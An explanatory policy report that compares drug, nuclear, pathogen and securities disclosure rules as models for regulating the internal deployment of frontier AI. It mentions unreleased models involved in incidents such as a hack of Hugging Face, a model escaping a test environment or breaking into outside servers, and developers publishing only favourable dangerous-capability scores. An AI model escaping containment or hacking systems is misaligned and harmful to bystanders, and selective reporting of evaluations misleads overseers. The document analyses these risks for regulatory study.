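# Pre-market disclosure rules for drugs, nuclear energy, pathogen research and securities as models for AI

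## What it means to disclose dangerous work before a product is sold

A pre-market disclosure regime is a set of legal duties to report work to an authority, or to the public, before anyone sells or releases a product that comes from it. Such regimes are exceptions, since most product law begins with the sale. The warranty runs from the purchase, and a court considers whether the product had a defect when it reached the buyer. This is too late for work that can cause harm before any sale. An untested drug can kill the first volunteer who takes it, years before pharmacies stock it, and a pathogen can escape from a laboratory that has never sold anything.

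Artificial intelligence has the same problem. The companies that build the strongest AI models use them for their own work for weeks or months before customers get access, and some models may never be released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that an AI developer should not be exempt from rules because it has nothing on the market, just as a laboratory with dangerous pathogens is not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That makes some kind of early duty to disclose look reasonable, but a legislature would still have to decide what event should trigger the duty and what an authority should be able to do with the report.

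### Frontier models and internal deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. Each law defines "frontier model" differently, and many use the amount of computing used to train the model.

To train a model, a developer runs a vast quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and after each batch shifts those numbers so that the network's predictions improve slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers have a rule of thumb for it:

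operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The attraction for lawmakers is that a developer can do this sum before training starts, whereas nobody can test what a model is able to do until the model exists. The weakness is that the sum stops when training does. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that a finished model can become far more capable if its owner lets it compute for longer on each problem.

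Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company that built it, before or without release to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a similar definition. Charnock and colleagues deliberately define it by task instead. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged" work such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. If a company releases a model at noon but keeps using it to write training code for its successor, internal deployment ends at noon under the first definition but continues under the second. The first definition suits a rule against secrecy, but a rule about AI systems building other AI systems probably needs the second.

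A developer can also release a model to the public without making all of its abilities available. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with the same underlying model as its restricted Mythos product, but the public version routed certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

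### Why a company keeps a model to itself

Some of the delay is ordinary engineering. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes how staff spend the weeks after training teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, building the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improving it on tasks that matter to customers. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds work with lawyers and cloud partners, and many niche skills that the company's own researchers can do without. For example, a model used only to speed up AI research does not need to be good at making slide decks.

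Meanwhile the model is already valuable to its makers, which gives them a motive to prolong the delay. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell competitors the tool that speeds up its own research. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's own report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. Release also exposes a model to distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on its outputs. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to hold back their large models for this reason and sell smaller ones that they had distilled themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and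 four expected public release, though so small a sample is only weak evidence of expert opinion. Participants also named pressures towards release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting.

Another concern is fear of the model itself. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the newest internal models. Some people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the company's critics agree on this point. Holding a model back keeps it from outsiders who would misuse it, but the model could still misbehave inside the company's own systems, an employee with bad intentions could misuse it, or a thief could steal it. Patel goes further, arguing that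 if a company's monitoring is too weak to stop a customer from getting help with a bioweapon, it is also too weak to supervise a model that is building the next model.

Secrecy also makes problems easier to miss. When a product is released, outsiders notice flaws and companies often fix them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use removes this check entirely. It also describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its best model today shapes which products exist later.

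### How far ahead the internal models are

According to the best published estimate, from the America First Policy Institute, the undisclosed models at top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026.

A second figure provides little confirmation. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guessed that the information from a job inside a frontier company is worth about as much as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. The most important part of that information concerns safety techniques and how the companies apply them. Buck thought employees no longer learned about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because competition had pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them.

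Individual cases vary a lot. According to Buck, OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it four months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, nine weeks before the general release of a model at that level. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recorded its observations on a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published a summary 47 days later, on 9 November. An average of these intervals would not be meaningful because they start and stop at different events (the end of training, an announcement, an outsider's test).

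By December 2026, two months is probably too low an estimate of the gap between unreleased and released models. Mills's sources described the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as "far more powerful" than the released ones. The America First Policy Institute expected the gap to widen as companies gave new models to selected partners first. Patel observes that when progress speeds up, more of it happens in the same two months. Buck expected competition to shrink the gap in the near term, but expected the gap to grow if one company got far ahead of its rivals and lost its reason to hurry.

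None of this is measurement, and outsiders have little to measure with. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a good deal of internal material. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, but not to publish it.

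### The five parts of a disclosure regime

METR got its access because Anthropic agreed to give it. A law that replaces such agreements has to specify what triggers a report, what the report must contain, who receives it, when it is due and what happens if a company doesn't file it.

The trigger is the event that creates the duty to disclose. For AI it could be a quantity of training compute, a capability that shows up in tests, the first internal use or the public release. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested a trigger based on the developer instead of a single model, such as the developer's total annual spending on AI research or on compute. The choice matters most for companies that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a startup from one of OpenAI's founders, had never released a model when the America First Policy Institute concluded that the US government had no visibility into the company.

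Charnock and colleagues sort the content the report must contain under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their questions include how long the models usually run without a human steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Disclosures may go to a regulator, the reporter's own institution or the public, and the choice affects how much a company can safely reveal. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside auditors.

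A disclosure rule sets when the report is due and how long, if at all, the work must wait. For benchmark scores, the same authors propose a report at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed delaying the work itself. As Patel describes the proposal, a company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The wait would start when training ends, whatever the company plans to sell. Patel would also require the model to be in public use throughout the wait.

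A disclosure law needs a penalty for companies that fail to report. It also has to specify whether the work may go ahead if the authority does not answer. This distinguishes notification, where the company may proceed without an answer, from approval, where it must wait.

Suppose a glue maker wants to try out a new solvent in its own factory and has no plans to sell it. The law requires the firm to tell a safety agency the solvent's name, quantity and known hazards no later than the day it makes the first litre, and fines a firm that doesn't. This kind of requirement is called notification, and it lets the firm send the form in the morning and start work that afternoon.

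If the form were instead due thirty days before the first litre, with nothing else changed, the agency would have that time to object. If it didn't object, the firm could start on day thirty-one. This would still be notification, but with a waiting period.

If the rule kept the thirty-day period but no longer treated the agency's silence as permission, a firm that had heard nothing by day thirty-one would have to wait for written consent, however long that took. The agency would then have approval power, even though the form was the same.

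Registration works like the Monday version, except that the form goes to an official register of solvents and the factories that hold them. If the registrar enters every firm that fills in the form, the register is a source of information, useful when a fire brigade needs to know what is in a building. But if the registrar can refuse a firm, and the law bars unregistered factories from holding the solvent, registration is a form of approval power.

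The distinction is currently disputed in AI policy. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws were no longer enough and that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards, as it can with cars, airplanes or drugs (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). This approval power would apply to release, so on its own it would leave a company free to use a blocked model internally.

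### Five rules from four fields

Stix and colleagues reviewed seven safety-critical industries for lessons about internal deployment of AI. They gave most attention to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these resembles harm from AI in its speed, its scale and the difficulty of undoing it. Two of the five rules compared here cover pathogens. Drugs and reactors resemble AI less in these respects, but they have detailed rules for the time before a product exists. Securities law was not part of that review, but it is included here because it relies so heavily on disclosure.

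- **Drugs:** a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the US Food and Drug Administration before it gives an unapproved drug to people, and must put many of its later trials on a public register.
- **Nuclear energy:** a company must have permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it starts to build a power reactor.
- **Possession of pathogens:** a laboratory must register with the federal government before it holds any of the listed pathogens and toxins known as select agents.
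- **Experiments:** a research institution that takes certain federal funding must have its own biosafety committee review specified biological experiments, the riskier ones before they begin.
- **Securities:** a company with publicly traded shares must publish specified information that matters to investors, some of it in regular reports and some within days of an event.

Several of these rules do more than require disclosure. The nuclear regulator can refuse a permit, the government can refuse to register a laboratory, and a biosafety committee can refuse an experiment. The investigational new drug application (IND) is a notification with a thirty-day wait, during which the Food and Drug Administration can order the sponsor to hold off. Only the trial register and the securities rule work mainly by making information public. A good safety record among reactor builders, for example, would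 therefore be weak evidence that reporting alone makes anyone careful, because the builders also needed a permit.

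## Drugs: reporting before the first person is exposed

A U.S. drug company can invent a compound, manufacture it and give it to hundreds of rats without filing anything with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before giving the compound to a person. Congress and the FDA built this system in stages, partly in response to disasters involving drugs such as sulfanilamide and thalidomide.

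The rules are in Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. They cover experiments that give an unapproved drug to even one person. Drugs meant only for test tubes or laboratory animals are exempt if the shipper labels them and records who received them. The rules apply whether or not anyone plans to sell the drug, which is their most useful feature as a model for AI. Of the 1,960 investigational new drug applications (INDs) that the FDA's drug centre received in 2025, 750 were for non-commercial research, according to the agency's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*.

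### What the sponsor files

The sponsor, the company or person responsible for a trial, must submit the animal and laboratory results that led it to conclude that the trial is reasonably safe. For each toxicology study meant to support safety, the FDA gets a full table of the data, not just a summary, and can do its own analysis. The sponsor must also name the people who judged the trial reasonably safe and give their qualifications.

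A section on manufacturing covers the drug's ingredients, who makes it and how, and the tests for strength and purity. The protocol, or trial plan, covers how many people will take part, whom the doctors will exclude, how they will set doses and what they will monitor. The sponsor must also disclose what it knows of earlier human use and any country that withdrew the drug for safety reasons. The FDA estimates that the paperwork takes about 300 hours per submission (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request*, 2026).

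The amount of detail the FDA expects depends on the phase of testing. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients and tests how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 may involve several thousand and is meant to show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. FDA reviewers concentrate on safety in Phase 1. In later phases, they also assess whether the trial is scientifically sound enough to support a decision on whether the drug can be sold.

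The thirty-day waiting period applies to the IND and does not restart with each phase. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can begin a new study as soon as it has sent the FDA the protocol and an ethics board has approved it. Testing can therefore expand from 40 people to 3,000 without a second wait, although the FDA can intervene at any point.

### Thirty days of silence

The thirty-day wait starts the day the FDA receives the IND, though the agency can clear the trial sooner. If the sponsor hears nothing in that time, it may begin the trial, but the FDA can still stop it later.

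That power is the clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. In Phase 1, the FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are unqualified, if the safety information they receive is misleading, or if the filing contains too little information to assess the risks. In later phases, it can also impose a hold if the study is badly designed. An official can give the order by telephone and send the written reasons within thirty days.

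When the FDA wrote the rules, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied in *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* that its reviewers had little time, since a trial could start thirty days after notice and then change considerably. An appeal that suspended the hold would have let the trial run during the appeal.

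Once the FDA places a trial on hold, the sponsor can no longer proceed just because the agency hasn't objected. The FDA is supposed to answer the sponsor's complete response to the hold within thirty days, but if it misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped until the agency allows it to resume.

The sponsor does need one explicit approval before the first dose, from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people in a study. The board must keep reviewing the trial afterwards. The doctors must obtain each volunteer's informed consent. For emergency research on patients who cannot consent, the sponsor cannot rely on the FDA's silence and must wait for written authorisation.

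The FDA uses its power to impose holds fairly often. In fiscal year 2013 its drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them, or about 9%, on hold within the first thirty days, most often over manufacturing information. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year. A Wall Street Journal count, reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023), found an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, and 747 in 2022 up to mid-December. These figures show that the FDA reads the filings and acts on them, but not how many injuries it prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened in the trials it stopped. A 2026 FDA proposal for an expedited IND pilot would keep the thirty-day review period and the power to impose a hold.

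### Reports after the first dose

Doctors in a trial must immediately tell the sponsor about any serious adverse event, whether or not they think the drug caused it. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, hospitalization and lasting disability. The sponsor then decides whether there is evidence that the drug caused the event and whether the event was unexpected, meaning that the safety information did not list it at that severity.

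If a reaction is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to notify the FDA and every participating investigator. If it is also fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven calendar days. The seven days run from when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15 days run from when it determines that the event qualifies. A sponsor that is slow to make that determination can therefore postpone the 15-day deadline, although the rules require it to review safety information promptly.

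A sponsor must also report findings from animal experiments or other people's studies if they suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug. If the sponsor concludes that the risk is unreasonable, it must stop the affected trials within five working days. Each year, the sponsor must send the FDA a progress report that lists every death and every person who dropped out after an adverse event. A sponsor that fails to report can lose its IND.

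Suppose a company wants to test a new painkiller in 40 healthy volunteers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | The FDA receives the IND. |
| 4 February | The FDA has not objected, so the IND goes into effect. The ethics board approved the trial in January. |
| 9 February | The first volunteer takes the first dose. |
| 10 March | A volunteer's liver fails. The safety information mentioned only raised liver enzymes. The doctor tells the company the same day. |
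| 17 March | Last day for the company's seven-day report to the FDA. |
| 18 March | The FDA telephones to impose a hold. No new volunteers may start, and those already taking the drug should normally stop. |
| 17 April | Last day for the FDA's written reasons. |
| 1 May | The company submits a complete response, with a lower dose and weekly liver tests. |
| 29 May | The FDA lifts the hold, two days before its deadline to reply. |
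| 8 July | A volunteer goes to hospital with a torn tendon. |
| 20 July | The company decides that the drug may have caused the injury. |
| 4 August | Last day for the 15-day report, counted from 20 July. |
| 5 April 2027 | Last day for the annual report, 60 days after the IND's first anniversary. |

### Who can see the filing

The public may never learn that any of this happened. Under Part 312, the FDA will not disclose even the existence of an IND unless someone has already made it public. A volunteer who took the drug can request a copy of any safety report about their own case, but an outsider cannot. A separate law requires many later trials to be listed on a public register.

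As a result, most news of clinical holds comes from the sponsors, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* notes. The Wall Street Journal had to file a freedom-of-information request to get some of the data for its count. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, wants the FDA to disclose which products are under investigation, partly because this would make it possible to publish holds. The FDA has moved slightly toward disclosure for drugs closer to sale. It has proposed to stop presuming that a marketing application's existence is confidential, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused April* (2026).

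Confidentiality is what makes the IND attractive to AI developers. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, and a confidential filing with a regulator largely avoids that problem. But when filings are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

### TGN1412: an authorised trial that went wrong

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy volunteers took part in a Phase 1 trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero, and two received a placebo, according to The Scientist's *UK drug trial effects were unpredicted*. TeGenero expected the antibody to calm the immune system, but it set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the proteins that immune cells use to trigger inflammation. All six who received it were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, and all survived, according to the review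 *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. Some had permanent injuries.

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and an independent ethics committee had both authorised the trial. The agency reviewed laboratory and animal data before authorising any first trial in people, according to Pink Sheet. TGN1412 therefore passed a stricter check than an American IND, under which a trial can begin unless the regulator objects. An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff later provisionally concluded that the animal studies had met the formal requirements but had not predicted a safe human dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. In its own investigation, the MHRA found some departures from good clinical practice but blamed "an unexpected biological effect", BioWorld reported.

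*TGN1412*, a review of the case, lists several reasons to worry that a sceptical reader could still have found in the filing. Monkeys given the drug had released low levels of cytokines, TeGenero had done too few tests on human cells, and it had based the starting dose on a fraction of the dose that seemed harmless in animals. The dosing plan was another warning, because giving the six volunteers the drug at about the same time meant nobody could see how the first person reacted before treating the others.

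No reader could have found the biological difference that probably mattered most. TGN1412 acts on CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* reports that the human T cells behind the reaction carry CD28 but the equivalent monkey cells do not, and that scientists did not know this in 2006. This difference may not fully explain the reaction. *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody design, argues that scientists also underestimated the role of a different part of the antibody.

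One expert told Pincock, in *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, that several groups routinely added an antibody to a blood sample and looked for a cytokine reaction, but that regulators did not require this test. It is uncertain whether this simple test would have revealed the danger of TGN1412. *New test could weed out dangerous drug trials* (Hopkin, 2006) reported that immunologists studying the accident later developed another test, which they thought might have done so.

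Disclosure came early enough, since the regulator had the file before anyone took the drug. But it was of limited use because the sponsor had not run the right test and the regulator had not asked for it. Reporting worked better after the accident. Parexel, the firm running the trial, said it had reported the reactions immediately, and the MHRA suspended the trial on the Tuesday, according to BioWorld. Duff's group recommended that similar trials give the first dose to one person and then wait, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported. This protects the other participants even from a danger that nobody has predicted.

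### What would count as first exposure to an AI model

To copy the IND, a legislature would have to decide which event in the life of an AI model corresponds to the first dose.

The most literal AI equivalent of a drug's first trial volunteer is the first user outside the company, since trial volunteers are usually outsiders too. A rule requiring companies to report before that user gets access would cover early access for selected partners as well as public release. It would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself, however dangerous, so Safe Superintelligence would have had nothing to file.

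Requiring a report at first use by staff would cover those models, but it is hard to say when use begins. Engineers question half-trained versions of a model to check its progress. This is closer to laboratory work, which the drug rules exempt, and reports on every version would overwhelm the regulator. But if the company could declare when testing was over, it would be choosing its own deadline. Using the definition from Charnock and colleagues, the duty could arise when a model first does privileged work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, rather than when an engineer first types a question into it.

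The third possibility is first access to outside systems, such as the open internet or another company's servers. From this point the model can harm people who have nothing to do with the developer. Mills's account of unreleased models and the Hugging Face hack supports this option. But a company can file in advance only about access it intends to give. If a model escapes from a test environment through a security flaw, the first harm may come minutes after the first access, and the filing will be too late.

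In the best AI equivalent of the drug rule, the duty to report would probably arise at the model's first privileged work or first planned outside access, whichever comes sooner. Both events take the model out of the laboratory, as the first dose does for a drug. An accidental escape would need an incident report, which would be more like the seven-day report than the IND.

The contents of the filing carry over more easily. Full results from tests of the model's abilities and behaviour would replace the animal data, and an account of its training and safeguards would replace the manufacturing section. The protocol would become a plan of use, setting out which teams get the model, for what tasks, with what permissions and under whose supervision. The counterpart to Duff's advice is to start with one small team and narrow permissions, and to wait before adding more. TGN1412 is a warning about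 the tests, because a model that behaves well in a simulated office may behave differently in a real one, for reasons its developer does not yet understand.

A 30-day waiting period would be a long delay for an AI developer, equal to half of the two-month lead that the America First Policy Institute estimated for unreleased models in early 2026. A drug usually spends years in trials, so a month at the start matters much less to its sponsor. Legislators would also have to decide which AI updates need a new filing. They could treat wider permissions for an existing model like a higher dose of a drug, which requires an amendment under Part 312 but no new wait.

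### Consent and counting

The comparison fails most seriously because AI can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Everyone who takes an experimental drug in an ordinary trial has consented, and the doctors keep a case history for each of them. The sponsor can report that two people out of 40 had liver failure, which indicates a much higher risk than two out of 4,000. A developer could keep similar records of the employees who use a new model, but they are not the main people in danger. A model might break into a stranger's server, or help someone make a weapon that kills people who have never heard of the model. Nobody can list these people in advance.

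Safety reports would be less reliable for AI than for drugs. The doctors at Northwick Park knew exactly who had received TGN1412 and when. The owner of a hacked server may not know that an AI model was responsible, or which one, so the developer might never receive the information that starts the seven-day reporting deadline. A hold would also be less dependable. When the FDA terminates an IND, the sponsor must recall or dispose of the unused drug, and it can use shipping records to trace it. An AI company can switch off the copies of a model on its own machines, but not a stolen copy.

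The missing consent also affects whether silence should count as permission. In a Phase 1 drug trial, a regulator who overlooks a danger usually exposes no more than 80 people, all of whom agreed to take part. For emergency research on patients who cannot consent, American law requires the regulator's written authorisation. The parallel is imperfect because those patients receive the drug, whereas most bystanders will never be harmed by a given AI model. Still, anyone who cites the IND as a precedent for letting AI companies proceed after thirty days of silence has to explain why people who never consented should get less protection from AI than from drugs.

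## Drugs: putting a trial on a public register

The FDA keeps INDs confidential, so a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug can't use them to find out how many trials the company ran. For a long time, doctors saw only the trials that someone had chosen to publish. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) lists cases in which drug makers were accused of withholding bad results, including a lawsuit over the antidepressant Paxil. Public registration is meant to fix this. The sponsor lists a trial publicly near its start, before anyone knows the results, and adds them later.

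### How a useless drug can look effective

Suppose a company has a drug that does nothing. It runs five trials, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo, and in every trial 50 of the placebo patients recover. In the five drug groups, luck alone produces 65, 53, 48, 44 and 40 recoveries. That makes 250 out of 500, the same as for the placebo. But if the company publishes only the trial with 65 recoveries, the drug seems to raise the recovery rate from 50% to 65%. The difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, which means luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Every number in the published article is true, but readers have no way to know about the other four trials.

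The same thing can happen inside a single trial. Suppose the useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure, such as blood pressure or days in hospital. If the researchers record ten unrelated measures, the chance that it looks good on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They can then write the article as if the trial had been designed to test that measure.

A register helps with both problems. Outsiders can count the trials on the list and notice that four of the five have no reported results. The entry also lists the primary outcome measure, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2020) defines as the most important measure in the trial's plan. If the published article features a different measure, a reader can see the switch.

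### The rules and their deadlines

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 created the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov. The Act required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, as Kaplan and Irvin (2015) describe in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. Sim and Detmer noted in 2005 that sponsors did not fully comply with registration laws.

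Medical journals then added their own penalty. From 2005, the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would publish a trial only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling anyone, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* According to the University at Buffalo's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting Requirements Summary Table* (2024), the journals do not require investigators to post results on the register, and their only sanction is refusal to publish. This works on researchers who want an article in a good journal, but not on a company that intends to keep a trial hidden.

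The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made it compulsory to report trial results. The sponsor must register a covered trial within 21 days after the first person enrols, according to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register. Results are due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. The reporting requirement originally applied only to trials of products that the FDA had already approved for some use. Regulations that took effect in January 2017 extended it to trials of unapproved products, and a federal court ruled in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, as *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports.

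A sponsor can postpone posting results if it certifies that it is still seeking approval for the product, or that it has applied or will soon apply to market an existing product for a new use. In the second case, the results are due 30 days after the FDA authorises the new use or another specified event occurs, according to LexBlog's *Compliance deadlines for new ClinicalTrials.gov requirements explained* (2016). The delay can last at most two years from the certification. If a company enrols the first patient in a Phase 2 trial on 1 March 2026 and collects the last data on 30 June 2027, it must register by 22 March 2026 and post results by 30 June 2028. If it files a certification just before the results deadline, it could lawfully wait until almost the end of June 2030.

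The fine can reach $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and the government can also withhold federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. If the sponsor hasn't corrected the problem within 30 days of a formal notice, it can owe up to $10,000 more for each further day. Only the daily fine could be a significant penalty for a large drug company.

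The American duty to register drug trials generally leaves out Phase 1. The regulations define a covered drug trial as a controlled investigation "other than a phase 1 clinical investigation". A first-in-human trial like that of TGN1412 could therefore take place in the United States with no legal duty to register it publicly. The exclusion makes some sense if the aim is to help doctors choose treatments, because Phase 1 trials provide little evidence of whether a drug works. But it is a serious gap for anyone who wants the public to know about dangerous work early.

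### Fewer successes after registration

Kaplan and Irvin examined whether trial results changed when registration arrived. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder, had supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

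The researchers chose large trials because nearly all of them are published, so unpublished failures can't easily explain the pattern. They suspected that investigators in the earlier period had picked their outcomes after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a heart-related measure other than the main one showed a significant benefit. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these later trials might have counted as successes. This is the most persuasive figure in the paper because it doesn't depend on comparing the two periods.

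The rest of the evidence does depend on that comparison, and a lot changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a switch to tougher comparison treatments, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They did not claim that registration caused the fall.

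The trials' dates are another reason to doubt that registration caused the whole drop from 57% to 8%. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them were probably registered after patients had enrolled. Something else, such as a stricter written protocol, may have held those investigators to their original outcome. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but this study can't show how much.

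### Missing results, and no fines

A register can change what sponsors report only if they use it. DeVito and Goldacre, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, downloaded the whole register in January 2021 and found 27,645 trials that the current regulations covered. Sponsors had registered 88.4% of them on time, and the late registrations were a median of 111 days late. Of the 8,863 trials with results due, however, only 39.5% had met the one-year deadline, and 68.8% had reported at any time. A 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre had found that 40.9% of 4,209 trials reported results on time, so compliance had not improved.

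Concealment is probably not the main reason sponsors fail to report results on time. Sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials reported 19% of their results on time, while those with at least 988 reported 66%. Large sponsors have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines. Industry also did better than average, at 45%. The campaign group TranspariMED points out in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) that university researchers often have little to gain from writing up a trial that failed.

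More recent figures suggest some progress. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the overdue studies that the law very probably covered. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5%, compared with 31% in DeVito and Goldacre's data, although the methods may differ. The FDA's and the tracker's figures differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers, and FDA staff have to check a trial's files to be sure. Both figures count results as reported even if they were posted very late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average, though some of those delays may have been lawful.

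Enforcement has been very light. DeVito told The Transmitter in 2020 that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed no fines for any of the eight, but it listed a response letter for all six dated before 2026, which suggests that sponsors take formal notices seriously. When a campaign group petitioned for fines, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

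On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED had recommended this and expected it to get hundreds of missing results reported, because similar reminders had worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

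Even so, the register lets researchers detect missing results. They can work out that a fifth or more are missing only because the sponsors registered the trials, and they can't do the same for unregistered trials.

### A register for AI tests and training runs

AI developers can also publish only their favourable results. In a test for dangerous abilities, a favourable result is a low score. Suppose a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards if a model can complete 30% of the steps in making a pathogen. Its staff try four reasonable versions of the test, with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, and the model scores 22%, 27%, 34% and 41%. If the developer publishes only the 22%, the model appears well below the threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in studies of how people use AI, in which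 a team runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

A dated public entry, filed before the first run, would prevent much of this. It would specify the model, the exact version of the test, the score that counts as dangerous and what the company will do if the model reaches it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, already asks developers to say what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. But *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues did not require advance registration, and that publishers and reviewers would have to agree to a mandate. It also acknowledged that registration can make projects longer and more stressful.

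Registering each large training run would reveal a different kind of selection, the choice of which models to release. A model shelved because it behaved badly is like an unpublished trial. If outsiders see only released models, they can't tell whether a company's methods usually produce safe models or whether it trained eight and released the best-behaved one.

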